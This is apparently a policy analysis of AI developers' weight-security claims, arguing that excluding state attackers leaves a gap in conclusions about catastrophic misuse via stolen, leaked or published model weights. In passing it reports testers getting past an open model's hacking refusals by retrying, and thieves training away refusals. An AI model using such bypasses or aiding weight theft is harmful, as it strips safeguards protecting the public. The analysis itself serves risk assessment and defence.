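AI may also make employees without access more dangerous. Such an employee might once have lacked the skill to break from an office laptop into the systems that hold the weights, but an AI agent that can find its own way through a network could supply that skill. Anthropic has kept these employees in scope, so keeping its existing promise may require stronger defences.

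### How to write a definition that can change

Developers should define the attackers in a claim by what they can do, and date the claim. For example, a developer might write that, as of December 2026, it expects to stop a team of ten skilled people with $1 million and six months. The team may use any publicly available AI model, including open models without safeguards, and may have one zero-day, but it has no government help or approved access to the weights. From these illustrative numbers, a reader could see that a student group with a dozen working zero-days falls outside the claim.

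This wording also settles most mixed cases. A hired gang is in scope if its client provides only money within the limit, and out of scope if the client also provides wiretaps, whoever the client is.

The date of a threat assessment matters because the facts change within months. On 22 September Martin wrote that no rise in attacks had yet matched the record pace of patching. By late November the NCSC was describing a marked rise that had begun that September. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urged organisations to reassess their risks. According to KBY Technologies, the agency considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. Anthropic's estimate of about ten capable non-state groups dates from 2024, and the company repeated it unchanged in February 2026.

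A fixed timetable for reviews is a reasonable minimum. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, and in each one it could restate which attackers its security claim covers and explain what had changed. But a major new model can arrive the week after a report. A clear jump in what models can do, such as the first time a model solves a test like Zero Energy, would be a better trigger for a review. Open models follow a few months later, so the developer would have some warning before criminals had the same ability.

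Each review should end with the company either strengthening its defences or narrowing its claim, and saying publicly which it has done. To find out which is necessary, the company could hire the team that its definition describes, give them the best AI tools available and let them try to reach the weights. If a team with the same budget gets much further in September than one did in March, the company will know its old claim no longer holds.

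## What harm could follow if a state stole the weights?

A state that stole a frontier model could use it for its own operations or to speed up its AI research. It could also pass the model on, lose control of it, or publish it for anyone to download. A developer that excludes states from its weight-security claim has not argued that the theft would fail, so all of these outcomes are part of its residual risk.

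The routes to harm differ in who ends up using the model and whether anyone still controls access to it. In each case, the developer loses every safeguard that depends on the developer running the model, and the thief can train away the model's refusals.

| Route | Final user | Most important safeguards lost | Who still controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state's own operations | Hackers, weapons scientists or police working for the state | Filters on hacking and weapons, monitoring, account bans | The state |
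| AI research | State laboratories and favoured companies | Defences against distillation, limits on bulk use | The state |
| Onward leakage | Other governments, companies, criminals or terrorists | Customer checks, filters, monitoring | Whoever supplied the copy, if anyone |
| Open publication | Anyone who can run the model | All of them, for every user | Nobody, apart from firms that rent out computing power |

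### Use by the state itself

The Zero Energy tests and the use of Claude by suspected state groups are good evidence that a stolen model would be useful for hacking. Anthropic bases its threat reports on records of customers' activity, so if those groups switched to a private copy, other defenders would lose a source of warning.

However, a state can already do a lot with free models. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an experiment with the Chinese model GLM-5.3. The model built working attacks on six releases of Firefox from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so a state could do the same without stealing anything. Stolen weights add harm only where the frontier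 model can do something that free models can't.

Unreleased models are the most valuable targets. A state can usually get access to a released model, using false accounts if necessary, but theft may be the only way to get an unreleased one. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* calls the theft of unreleased models the real risk to US interests and argues that these models could strengthen China's military. The military benefit is plausible, but the article gives no example of it.

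In weapons work, a government's chemical, biological or nuclear scientists would use the stolen model, and the main safeguards lost would be the filters on those subjects and the monitoring behind them. A poor government with a few trained staff would gain more from the model than one that already employs experts, but it might be unable to steal the model itself and have to get it from an ally. No public case shows stolen weights helping a weapons programme. How much they could help depends on whether a model can do the work of scarce specialists, which Anthropic stopped short of claiming in August.

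A security service could also use a stolen model to watch its own population. Suppose it intercepts 10 million messages a day, averaging 100 words each, or about 1.3 billion tokens in total. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper end of RAND's 2024 estimate for running a model, reading them all would cost about $6,700 a day. The developer could not enforce its rules against surveillance, because there would be no account to ban. But an open model would probably pick out signs of dissent well enough, so stolen weights might add little to repression.

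### A faster start in AI research

A state laboratory, or a company the government favours, could use copies of a stolen model for programming and research. It could also train the model further without paying for the original training run, or use the model's outputs to train other models. Anthropic's defences against distillation would not prevent this, because the thief could record everything the model produced.

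A state that stole only the weights would have the finished model but not the methods used to make it, although a model that is good at research might help to rediscover them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that losing the methods too could erode a technological lead.

Computing power would also limit what a state could do with stolen weights. A laboratory with a tenth of the developer's chips could run about a tenth as many copies, and the chips running them would be unavailable for experiments. Its model would be as good as the developer's on the day of the theft, but it would still have less hardware, and the developer would keep improving its own version.

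No state theft of model weights is publicly known, so any estimate of how much one would speed up a state's research is conjecture. Anthropic has promised to delay work on models that could automate research when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A theft could also undermine that promise, because Anthropic might slow down in the mistaken belief that no one else had such a model, and then hurry once it discovered the theft.

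### Onward leakage and EternalBlue

Onward leakage is the spread of stolen weights from the first thief to others by sale, gift, a second theft or publication. It matters for a bounded claim because it could give the model to groups that the developer says it can keep out.

The best-documented precedent is EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency built to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency kept the flaw secret from Microsoft for years. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool, and two very damaging attacks followed within three months.

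On 12 May 2017, the ransomware WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. England's National Health Service (NHS) was not a specific target, but *Investigation* (2017), by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports that the attack disrupted at least 80 of 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 or more appointments, and five emergency departments had to send some patients elsewhere. The damage would have been worse if a researcher had not activated a kill switch that evening.

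NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine, where it entered companies through hacked accounting software they used for tax returns. It then reached multinational firms through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs, and the drug maker Merck lost about $670 million.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identifies eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, which reported costs of about $1.8 billion in total. It conservatively estimates that their customers lost another $7.3 billion because their suppliers had stopped working. Neither figure includes losses at Ukrainian firms. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) reports losses of nearly $1 billion for three victims, and CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other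 major hacks* cites estimates of worldwide losses of up to $10 billion.

This damage had causes besides the leak. Microsoft had released a patch before either attack, but many victims had not installed it. NotPetya also stole passwords with a second tool, Mimikatz, which let it spread even to patched machines.

Russian officers launched NotPetya, and the main suspects for WannaCry are hackers linked to North Korea. EternalBlue shows that a very capable intelligence agency can lose control of a secret tool, and that others can do enormous damage with it within weeks. It is weaker evidence that such tools leak to criminals or terrorists, because both attacks seem to have come from other states.

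In a more recent case, an iPhone hacking kit called Coruna did reach criminals. According to Help Net Security's *Coruna*, Google's researchers first saw it in February 2025, used by a surveillance company's customer. In July a suspected Russian espionage group was using it on Ukrainian websites, and in December it appeared on fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* identifies the first user as a government and the last as Chinese cybercriminals. It also cites two former employees of the US contractor L3Harris, who told TechCrunch that the company's hacking division built at least part of the kit.

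Google Threat Intelligence Group has also tracked a second iPhone kit, DarkSword, among several surveillance companies and suspected state groups since November 2025. One of those groups is the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna.

Coruna, a tool for hacking Apple devices, passed from a government to thieves in about ten months. Most of the flaws it exploited were years old, and Apple has fixed most or all of them. Perhaps holders guard such tools less carefully as the tools get older. If so, a state might be more willing to share a stolen model once it had a better one, though there is no known case of this happening with model weights.

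### How weights differ from an exploit

Weights are much harder to move than an exploit because they are so much larger. The WannaCry program was less than 4 megabytes. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) puts Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, more than 700,000 times as much as WannaCry. That size is a serious obstacle for a thief who has to get past a developer's limits on outgoing data, but a much smaller one once the file is on the thief's own network, where a dishonest officer could copy it onto a portable drive.

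Large models also need expensive hardware. If an AI chip holds 140 gigabytes, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill 20 chips. Even Moonshot ran short of computing power. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model. But Moonshot was serving a mass market, whereas a criminal group needs only one running copy and could rent the chips for it.

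A state with few processors is unlikely to sell public access to a stolen model. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a country like Russia has too few to match OpenAI's prices, so it would not normally make money this way. It could still sell the weights to a few buyers.

A leak of weights would probably not cause worldwide damage in a single day, because each person who gets a leaked model has to put it to use, whereas WannaCry and NotPetya spread on their own. The harm would depend on how many people got the model and what they wanted to do with it.

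A patch closes the flaw that an exploit depends on, but nobody can patch a copy of a model that someone else holds. The stolen model keeps its abilities and only falls behind newer ones. Falling behind makes it less useful for hacking, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the same flaws first. Falling behind matters less for help with a known biological weapon, since instructions that work today would mostly still work in five years.

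### Open publication

Weights of leading models have leaked to the public before. RAND cites the leaks of a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. No government is known to have been behind either leak, so these cases are not evidence that states publish what they steal.

A government might publish a rival's stolen weights to destroy their commercial value, or a disloyal officer might leak them. Secrecy looks like the better choice for most states, because publishing the weights would give up their own advantage and give the model to their enemies too. But publication would spread the model to more people than any other route, including people the developer's safeguards are meant to stop.

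*Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, argues that people should assume every frontier model will eventually be able to give terrorists meaningful help if nothing prevents it. The commentary bases this forecast on the steady growth in what models know. The evidence that refusals would not hold is firmer. In the tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

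### Why the added harm might be small

A state that steals a model has good reason to guard it, because sharing it would give away the advantage and might expose the theft. That makes deliberate sharing less likely but does little to prevent unintended leaks. The NSA had the same reasons to keep its EternalBlue exploit secret, but the exploit leaked in 2017.

Other governments can also threaten sanctions, criminal charges or retaliation. These threats should work best against conspicuous acts that most governments already have their own reasons to avoid, such as arming terrorists with a stolen model. They work less well against quiet use, because the victim has to discover the theft and identify the thief. The US charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya more than three years after the attack, and all six lived in Russia. Threatening a state also does not deter a gang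 that already has a copy.

A better argument is that many potential users already have access to a model nearly as good as the stolen one. A state whose own companies are close to the frontier gains only the difference between their models and the stolen one. Everyone else can download an open-weight model, so their gain depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Several groups estimated this lag in 2026 by checking how long ago closed models had matched the best open ones. AISI used 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open model when it came out in June. Epoch AI and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on indices combining many tests.

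| Source | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months; 6 for the best US open model |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

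At least one estimate is longer. A CAISI evaluation cited by FutureSearch put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Even so, judging by these figures, someone who steals a released model usually has it for less than a year before an equally good one is free to everyone. If a stolen model took ten months to reach criminals, as Coruna did, they could by then have downloaded one just as good.

Limited hardware may not hold back small groups for long either. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

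### Why a few months could still matter

These estimates are backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes them from a forward-looking gap, the time open models will need to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking gap could be much longer after a sudden advance. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

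Even an ordinary lag between open and closed models can be decisive for difficult attacks. Lyptus measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a person, and estimates that the length of task the best models can manage doubles every 5.7 months. It also estimates that open models lag closed ones by 5.7 months, so the best open model should manage tasks about half as long as the best closed one. If the closed model can manage a three-hour task, the open one can manage a task of an hour and a half. Stealing the closed model would then help a great deal with an attack that takes two and a half hours, but little with a one-hour attack, which the open model could already manage.

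Open models also lag further behind what a state could steal than the published figures show, because those figures compare them with closed models that customers can use. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which a thief inside a developer's network could take.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, and an open release at least gives them notice. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 22 days after it came out. A secret theft would shorten the preparation time without defenders knowing.

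The lag for biological weapons is unclear, because all these estimates measure general ability or hacking, and AISI says its results do not carry over to other abilities. If the makers of open models removed dangerous biological knowledge, a stolen frontier model might remain the only source of serious help for years. There is little sign of such restraint so far. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models CAISI compared it with.

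The argument that open models make theft by a state harmless applies equally to theft by criminals, so a developer that uses it to justify excluding states would also have to accept that protecting weights from criminals does nothing to prevent misuse. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 because it thought its model might give dangerous help that people could not easily get elsewhere. As long as that is true, a copy that reaches a criminal group through a state is just as dangerous as one the group stole itself.

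## Can a claim limited to weaker attackers support a conclusion about catastrophic misuse?

A developer that shows only that weaker attackers would fail to steal its weights has not shown that catastrophic misuse is unlikely. The developer also needs a premise about states, even if it worries only about misuse by small groups, because such a group could get a copy that a state had stolen. Anthropic rates the risk from chemical and biological weapons as low. Its rating for new kinds of weapon depends on what its models cannot yet do, but its rating for known weapons depends partly on a premise about states that it has hardly argued for.

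### The missing premise

In simplified form, a developer with a bounded claim might argue as follows:

1. Without safeguards, the model could give serious help to someone planning a catastrophe.
2. The safeguards on the developer's own service stop its users from getting that help.
3. Attackers up to a stated level would almost certainly fail to steal the weights.
4. Therefore, the model is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe.

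The conclusion does not follow. Suppose an intelligence service steals the weights, trains away the refusals and gives the model to its country's weapons scientists. Premises 2 and 3 are still true, because nobody got past the filters and premise 3 concerned only weaker attackers. The premises support the narrower conclusion that the model is unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through the developer's service or through a copy stolen by a weaker attacker.

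The developer might try to repair the argument by concluding only that small groups are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with the model. This conclusion still needs a further premise, that attackers above the stated level are unlikely to steal the weights and let a copy reach a small group. Most of the attackers in premise 3 are small groups, but the premise covers only who steals the weights, and a small group could misuse weights that someone else stole. For example, if a state stole the weights, one of its officers could sell a copy to a terrorist group, which would then have an unprotected model.

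Premise 2 has a similar gap if the developer also leaves states out of its protections against misuse, as Anthropic seems to do in one appendix to its February risk report.

### Adding up the risk from theft

The size of the gap depends on three probabilities for each class of attacker. The total risk from theft is the sum of their products:

Risk from theft = sum over attacker classes of P(attempt) × P(success given attempt) × P(catastrophe given success)

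An attempt here means a serious effort to steal the weights within a year, and it succeeds if the attacker gets a working copy. The last factor should count only catastrophes that would not have happened without that copy, so it is zero if a free model would have worked just as well. The sum overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe, because two classes of attacker could each cause one, but only slightly when the risks are small.

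A security claim limited to weaker attackers covers only one of the three factors, the attacker's chance of success, and only for some classes of attacker. The invented numbers below show how much the other factors and the excluded classes can matter.

| Invented example | Attackers | Attempt | Success given attempt | Catastrophe given success | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More dangerous states | Covered by the claim | 90% | 1% | 2% | 0.018% |
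| More dangerous states | States | 50% | 40% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Less dangerous states | Covered by the claim | 90% | 1% | 2% | 0.018% |
| Less dangerous states | States | 50% | 40% | 0.01% | 0.002% |

With the more dangerous states, the total risk is 0.218 per cent a year, and states account for about 92 per cent of it. Even if the developer made theft by criminals impossible, the total would fall only to 0.2 per cent. With the less dangerous states, the total risk is 0.02 per cent a year and states account for a tenth of it, so the developer's claim covers most of the risk.

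The developer's defences and test results are the same in both examples. The only difference is how likely a state is to cause a catastrophe once it has the weights, and no test of the developer's security can measure that.

Anthropic also excludes roughly ten non-state groups. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40 per cent. Some of these groups might be more willing than a government to sell a copy, so an argument about states alone would not fully support a conclusion about catastrophic misuse.

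### How leakage changes the sum

For a state, the last factor in the formula has two parts, because the harm can come from the state or from someone who gets the weights from it:

P(catastrophe given success) = P(catastrophe through the state's own use) + P(leak) × P(catastrophe given leak)

The example with less dangerous states counted only the state's own use of the weights. Suppose a stolen copy also has a 10 per cent chance of reaching small groups, which then have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the same chance as a criminal group that steals the weights itself. Leakage adds 50% × 40% × 10% × 2%, or 0.04 per cent a year, which triples the total risk to 0.06 per cent. Two thirds of that risk comes from small groups that did not steal the weights themselves.

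Leakage from states can be the main route to misuse by small groups even if the chance of a leak is fairly small. In the example, the attackers covered by the claim have a 0.9 per cent chance of obtaining the weights in a year (90% × 1%), and states have a 20 per cent chance (50% × 40%). If a leaked copy is as dangerous as one that criminals stole directly, leakage is the larger risk once the chance that a state's stolen copy leaks exceeds 4.5 per cent (0.9 ÷ 20).

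If the developer then improved its security so that criminals succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, the break-even chance of a leak would fall to 0.45 per cent. As a developer gets better at stopping criminals, a larger share of the remaining risk from small groups depends on what states do.

A leaked copy might be less dangerous than a directly stolen one if free models are just as capable by the time it arrives, or more dangerous if it reaches many groups at once. Either way, the developer needs some estimate of leakage before it can draw a conclusion about small groups.

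### Premises that would close the gap

A claim limited to weaker attackers could support a conclusion about catastrophic misuse if the developer also showed that states are unlikely to try to steal the weights, unlikely to succeed, unlikely to misuse them, or unlikely to let them leak. Some of these premises would support the conclusion more strongly than others.

| Premise | Evidence it would need | Main difficulty |
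|---|---|---|
| States are unlikely to try | Current assessments of what each capable state's intelligence service is targeting | Most of this information is secret, and a state's priorities can change without warning |
| States are unlikely to succeed | Trial thefts by a team with a state's resources, at the developer and at every company that hosts the weights | The developer would need the level of security it has said it lacks |
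| States are unlikely to misuse the weights | What the model would add to each state's weapons and hacking programmes, and how that state has used similar abilities | Outsiders know little about secret programmes |
| States are unlikely to leak the weights | How well each state guards its secret tools, and who would get a copy if it failed | States have lost control of hacking tools, and no known case involves weights |

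A claim limited to weaker attackers can support a conclusion about catastrophic misuse if the developer also shows that states won't try to steal the weights or won't succeed, since a state that never gets the weights can neither misuse nor leak them. Otherwise, the developer must show both that states wouldn't misuse the model and that they are unlikely to leak it, because a state that would never misuse the model might still lose control of it. If the conclusion covers only misuse by small groups, the developer needs to show only that leaks are unlikely.

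"Unlikely" also needs a fairly precise meaning. Suppose a developer wants theft by states to add no more than 0.01 percentage points to the annual risk of catastrophe, and states have a 20 per cent chance of stealing the weights each year. Then at most one theft in 2,000 may lead to a catastrophe. Even if states never misused the model themselves, and only 2 per cent of leaks ended in catastrophe, the chance of a leak after a theft could be no higher than 2.5 per cent. The fact that governments usually guard valuable secrets doesn't show that the chance is that low.

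An average across states can also mislead. One state might have a 30 per cent chance of stealing the weights and a 1 per cent chance of then leaking them, while another has a 5 per cent chance of stealing them and a 50 per cent chance of then leaking them. The probability of a leak is 0.3 per cent for the first state and 2.5 per cent for the second. In this example, a developer that studied only the state most likely to steal the weights would miss most of the risk of a leak.

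The developer does not need any of the four premises if it can show that premise 1 of the original argument is false because the model could not give serious help even without safeguards. This works only while the model is too weak to give such help.

### Keeping the condition attached

A developer that cannot support any of these premises can still conclude that, if no excluded attacker gets the weights, catastrophic misuse is unlikely. This conclusion holds if the evidence about safeguards and weaker attackers is sound. It is useful because a government that knows more than the developer about foreign intelligence services could judge how likely the excluded attackers are to get the weights.

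A risk estimate that assumes no state has the weights can mislead readers who overlook that assumption. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent if no state has the weights and 1 per cent if one does, and there is a 20 per cent chance that one does. The overall risk is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1%, or 0.28 per cent. A reader who mistook 0.1 per cent for the overall risk would underestimate that risk by almost two thirds.

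Readers can easily mistake a conditional rating such as "low" for an unconditional one, because the rating fits in a table cell and its conditions usually do not. A developer could keep the condition with the rating by writing, for example, "low if no state obtains the weights; not assessed otherwise".

### Absolute risk and added risk

A conclusion about misuse can also concern either marginal or absolute risk. Anthropic defines marginal risk as the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems, and absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices.

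The difference is large for theft by states, because a state needs to steal only one good model. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and a state has an independent 10 per cent chance of stealing each one. Its chance of getting at least one is about 41 per cent. If one developer made its weights impossible to steal, the state's chance would fall only to about 34 per cent. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that it adds less than 7 percentage points, even though the combined risk is about 41 per cent.

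A developer can therefore argue that its weakness against states adds little risk if its competitors' models are about as capable and as easy to steal. A developer whose model is clearly the best cannot make this argument, because a state could not get the same abilities elsewhere. The argument also does not support a claim about absolute risk, because if every developer copied Anthropic's practices, all of them would leave states out of their security claims.

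Anthropic said in February that each of its ratings for weapons held for both kinds of risk. The claim about absolute risk is more demanding, because it requires catastrophe to be unlikely even when no company in the industry claims it can stop states from stealing its model weights.

### Known weapons in the February report

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. It defined this risk as individuals or small groups with limited resources gaining access to such weapons. A state could therefore contribute to it only by giving someone else the weights or help from the model.

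Anthropic was unsure whether its models were capable enough to create the danger. In one trial, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 per cent on average, and those with only the internet scored 25 per cent. The ratio of 2.53 was slightly below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its threshold for ASL-3. Every plan contained critical errors. Anthropic did not repeat the trial with the more capable Opus 4.6. Because it could not rule the danger out, it relied on its safeguards.

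The safeguards analysis focuses on people who need help for weeks or months, because Anthropic expects a beginner's weapons project to take about that long. A jailbreak that works for an afternoon is therefore a limited danger, since Anthropic can fix it. But anyone with a copy of the weights has help for as long as the project lasts, so by Anthropic's account of what a beginner needs, a leaked copy would be one of the most useful things to have.

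In Anthropic's two scenarios for stolen weights, the thief either wants the weapon or makes the model widely available. Neither scenario covers a state that quietly gives a copy to one group. Anthropic might notice a wide release and get it shut down, but it would have little chance of noticing a private handover.

Anthropic considers private sales of jailbreaks unlikely to matter, because every buyer would have to keep the secret and the person making the weapon would have to be among the buyers. A state that chose to arm a particular group would easily meet both conditions. One of Anthropic's eight scenarios is fully redacted and might cover private transfers of weights, but a public reader can't count it as support for the rating.

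The bioterrorism research that Anthropic cites has a similar limit. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* examines individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic, and notes that misuse by states requires separate analysis. That scope is reasonable, but it means the study can't supply the missing premise about what states would do with stolen weights.

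In its February reasoning, Anthropic mainly excludes theft by states, though it briefly argues against one form of leakage. It still gives its rating without a condition. The rating may well be right, since few people want to cause an epidemic and a state has good reasons not to arm them, but readers have to supply most of that argument themselves.

### New weapons in the February report

Anthropic rated the risk from new kinds of weapon as low, with substantial uncertainty. It based this rating on the models' limited abilities, so the rating does not depend on an assumption about theft.

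The evidence about the model's abilities was mixed. Anthropic had experts with doctorates use the model to try to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic required to rule out serious help. Specialists who questioned the model for two days found that it sped up and broadened their research but did not consistently produce new biological ideas. But it scored 0.603 on a test of creative biology, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates, and passed the upper threshold on three of six computational tasks.

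Anthropic removed some training data to make the model less dangerous, which reduced its performance somewhat. It thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo this by training the model further. A state is an obvious candidate, so a good argument from the model's limited ability has to cover the model a thief could make as well as the one Anthropic tested.

The exclusion matters more here than for known weapons because of who the likely users are. Anthropic is concerned with moderately well-resourced programmes, and it cites a US State Department report as credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist. A state running such a programme could both steal the model and misuse it. If a future model could give that state serious help, Anthropic could no longer cite the model's limited ability, and its security claim would not cover the programme most likely to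 want the model.

Anthropic explains in a footnote that it concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because developing them depends more on knowledge, whereas access to materials is a greater obstacle to nuclear and radiological weapons. This is a good reason to expect little nuclear risk from small groups, but a weaker one for governments, some of which already have the materials. Anthropic says it is working with the US Department of Energy to check its assessment of nuclear risks.

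### What changed in August

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for known weapons from very low to low, and applied the change to February as well, because its biological weapons filters for contractors had failed for eleven months. The Next Web considered this failure the most serious matter in the new report. According to rud.is, it affected about 50,000 people, whom only the contracting companies had vetted. Anthropic searched the transcripts it had kept, flagged 62 that did not come from safety testing, and found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

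Anthropic's February rating turned out to be too optimistic because the company had wrongly assumed that its filters were working. With the contractors, it could at least search the transcripts afterward. If a state had a private copy of the weights, Anthropic would have no transcripts to search, and so no similar way to correct a rating based on the false assumption that the weights were safe.

For new weapons, Anthropic kept its rating of low with substantial uncertainty. By thezvi's account, it broke the risk into steps:

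- Each threat actor has a 1–10 per cent chance of trying to develop a weapon of this kind.
- Each attempt has a 1–10 per cent chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19.
- A finished weapon has a 5–20 per cent chance of use per decade, mostly deliberate.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate of the overall risk and cites other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Thezvi asks how many actors Anthropic has in mind. Multiplying the per-actor figures by ten actors would give both of Anthropic's overall figures.

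Thezvi thinks several of these numbers are too low. Anthropic calls an attempt unlikely, although it also believes secret programmes are operating. The chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, and a 5 per cent chance of use looks optimistic given how often accidental releases have happened. Thezvi adds that even a 2 per cent chance per decade of something far worse than COVID-19 would make this a very important risk to contain.

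These steps resemble the formula for theft, but they begin with a decision to develop a weapon and leave out how a programme gets its AI model. Suppose, using the high figures for ten programmes, that an unfiltered model doubles a programme's chance of success from 10 to 20 per cent. The total risk per decade then rises from 2 to 2.2 per cent if one programme steals the model and keeps it to itself, or to 4 per cent if the model leaks to all ten.

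Even the smaller increase, an extra 0.2 percentage points per decade, comes to an expected loss of about $28 billion a year if the damage is ten times that of COVID-19. In February, Anthropic cited an estimate that COVID-19 had cost the world about $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, and it expects a new weapon to be able to do at least ten times as much damage. A risk can therefore be correctly called "low" and still be large enough that leaving out one route to it matters.

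### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold for new weapons?

Anthropic does not consider the threshold for new weapons crossed. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 had the abilities it associates with known weapons but fell short of the threshold for new ones. The August report, which covered Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model, did not go as far as saying that the company's models could replace scarce experts. In the later documentation for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic held its judgement on biological risk "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

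Thezvi is less convinced. In thezvi's reading, the tests showed that Mythos 5 gave substantial help with biology, which Anthropic partly discounted by pointing to the model's weak ideas and poor strategic judgement. Anthropic still put very strict filters on biological questions. The filters were a sensible response to uncertainty about customers, but they don't protect against someone who steals the weights.

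According to rud.is, Anthropic's Fable 5, which anyone can use, has the same weights as Mythos 5, which is available only by invitation, but its filters cover more subjects. A state that stole Fable 5's weights would therefore get Mythos 5 without an invitation. The filters make the public product safer than the model inside it, but that protection depends on keeping the weights secret.

### Anthropic's plan and its recommendation

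In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument about misuse at each threshold, and the argument must cover more people as models become more capable.

| What the model could do | Whose misuse the argument should cover | Anthropic's own security plan | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help beginners with known weapons | Individuals and small teams | Maintain or improve on ASL-3 | Yes, but without a guarantee |
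| Stand in for scarce experts on new weapons | All threat actors, including well-resourced teams | At least ASL-3 | It gives no expectation |
| Automate the work of large research teams | Everyone, including users backed by top-tier states | Research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers | It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but without a guarantee |

For known weapons, Anthropic's plan roughly matches its own recommendation, except for the risk that a state steals the weights and passes them on. The recommended conclusion covers any small team that causes harm "via theft of model weights", whoever the thief is, so ASL-3 can support it only with an added premise about whether states would share weights they stole.

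The mismatch is much greater for new weapons, where Anthropic recommends security at about SL4. The company's own plan is to add to ASL-3 by extending its protections to more uses of the model, identifying the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advising policymakers on how to detect them early. Better detection might help against any weapons programme, including one with stolen weights, but wider filters would affect only people who use Anthropic's service.

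"At least as strong" sets a minimum, so Anthropic could have much stronger security than ASL-3 when it crosses this threshold. But if it had only ASL-3 in place, it could not conclude from its security that well-resourced programmes were unlikely to misuse the model. The competition argument may explain why Anthropic won't promise SL4 unilaterally, but it doesn't show that such misuse is unlikely.

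Anthropic would still have its estimate that such programmes rarely start, succeed and use what they make. That estimate is a version of the premise that states are unlikely to misuse the weights, and it is better than nothing. However, a model that crosses the threshold would, by definition, remove the shortage of experts, which is the main obstacle to success. Once Anthropic announced that a model had crossed the threshold, it could no longer use its old estimate of the chance of success.

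For automated research, Anthropic's plan includes projects that might eventually make the recommended argument possible. Williams and Freund note that the company describes the related roadmap goals as "no hard commitments". Until those projects succeed, Anthropic can draw only a conclusion that depends on states not obtaining the weights.

Anthropic's policy has a procedure for going ahead when the argument for safety is incomplete. If Anthropic finds that absolute risk is high and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that its own systems add little to it, it must compare its models and protections with those of its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. But the procedure applies only after Anthropic has judged absolute risk to be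 high. If that judgement leaves out theft by states, Anthropic could rate the risk "low" and never have to follow the procedure.

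## Who is responsible for the risk that the claim leaves out?

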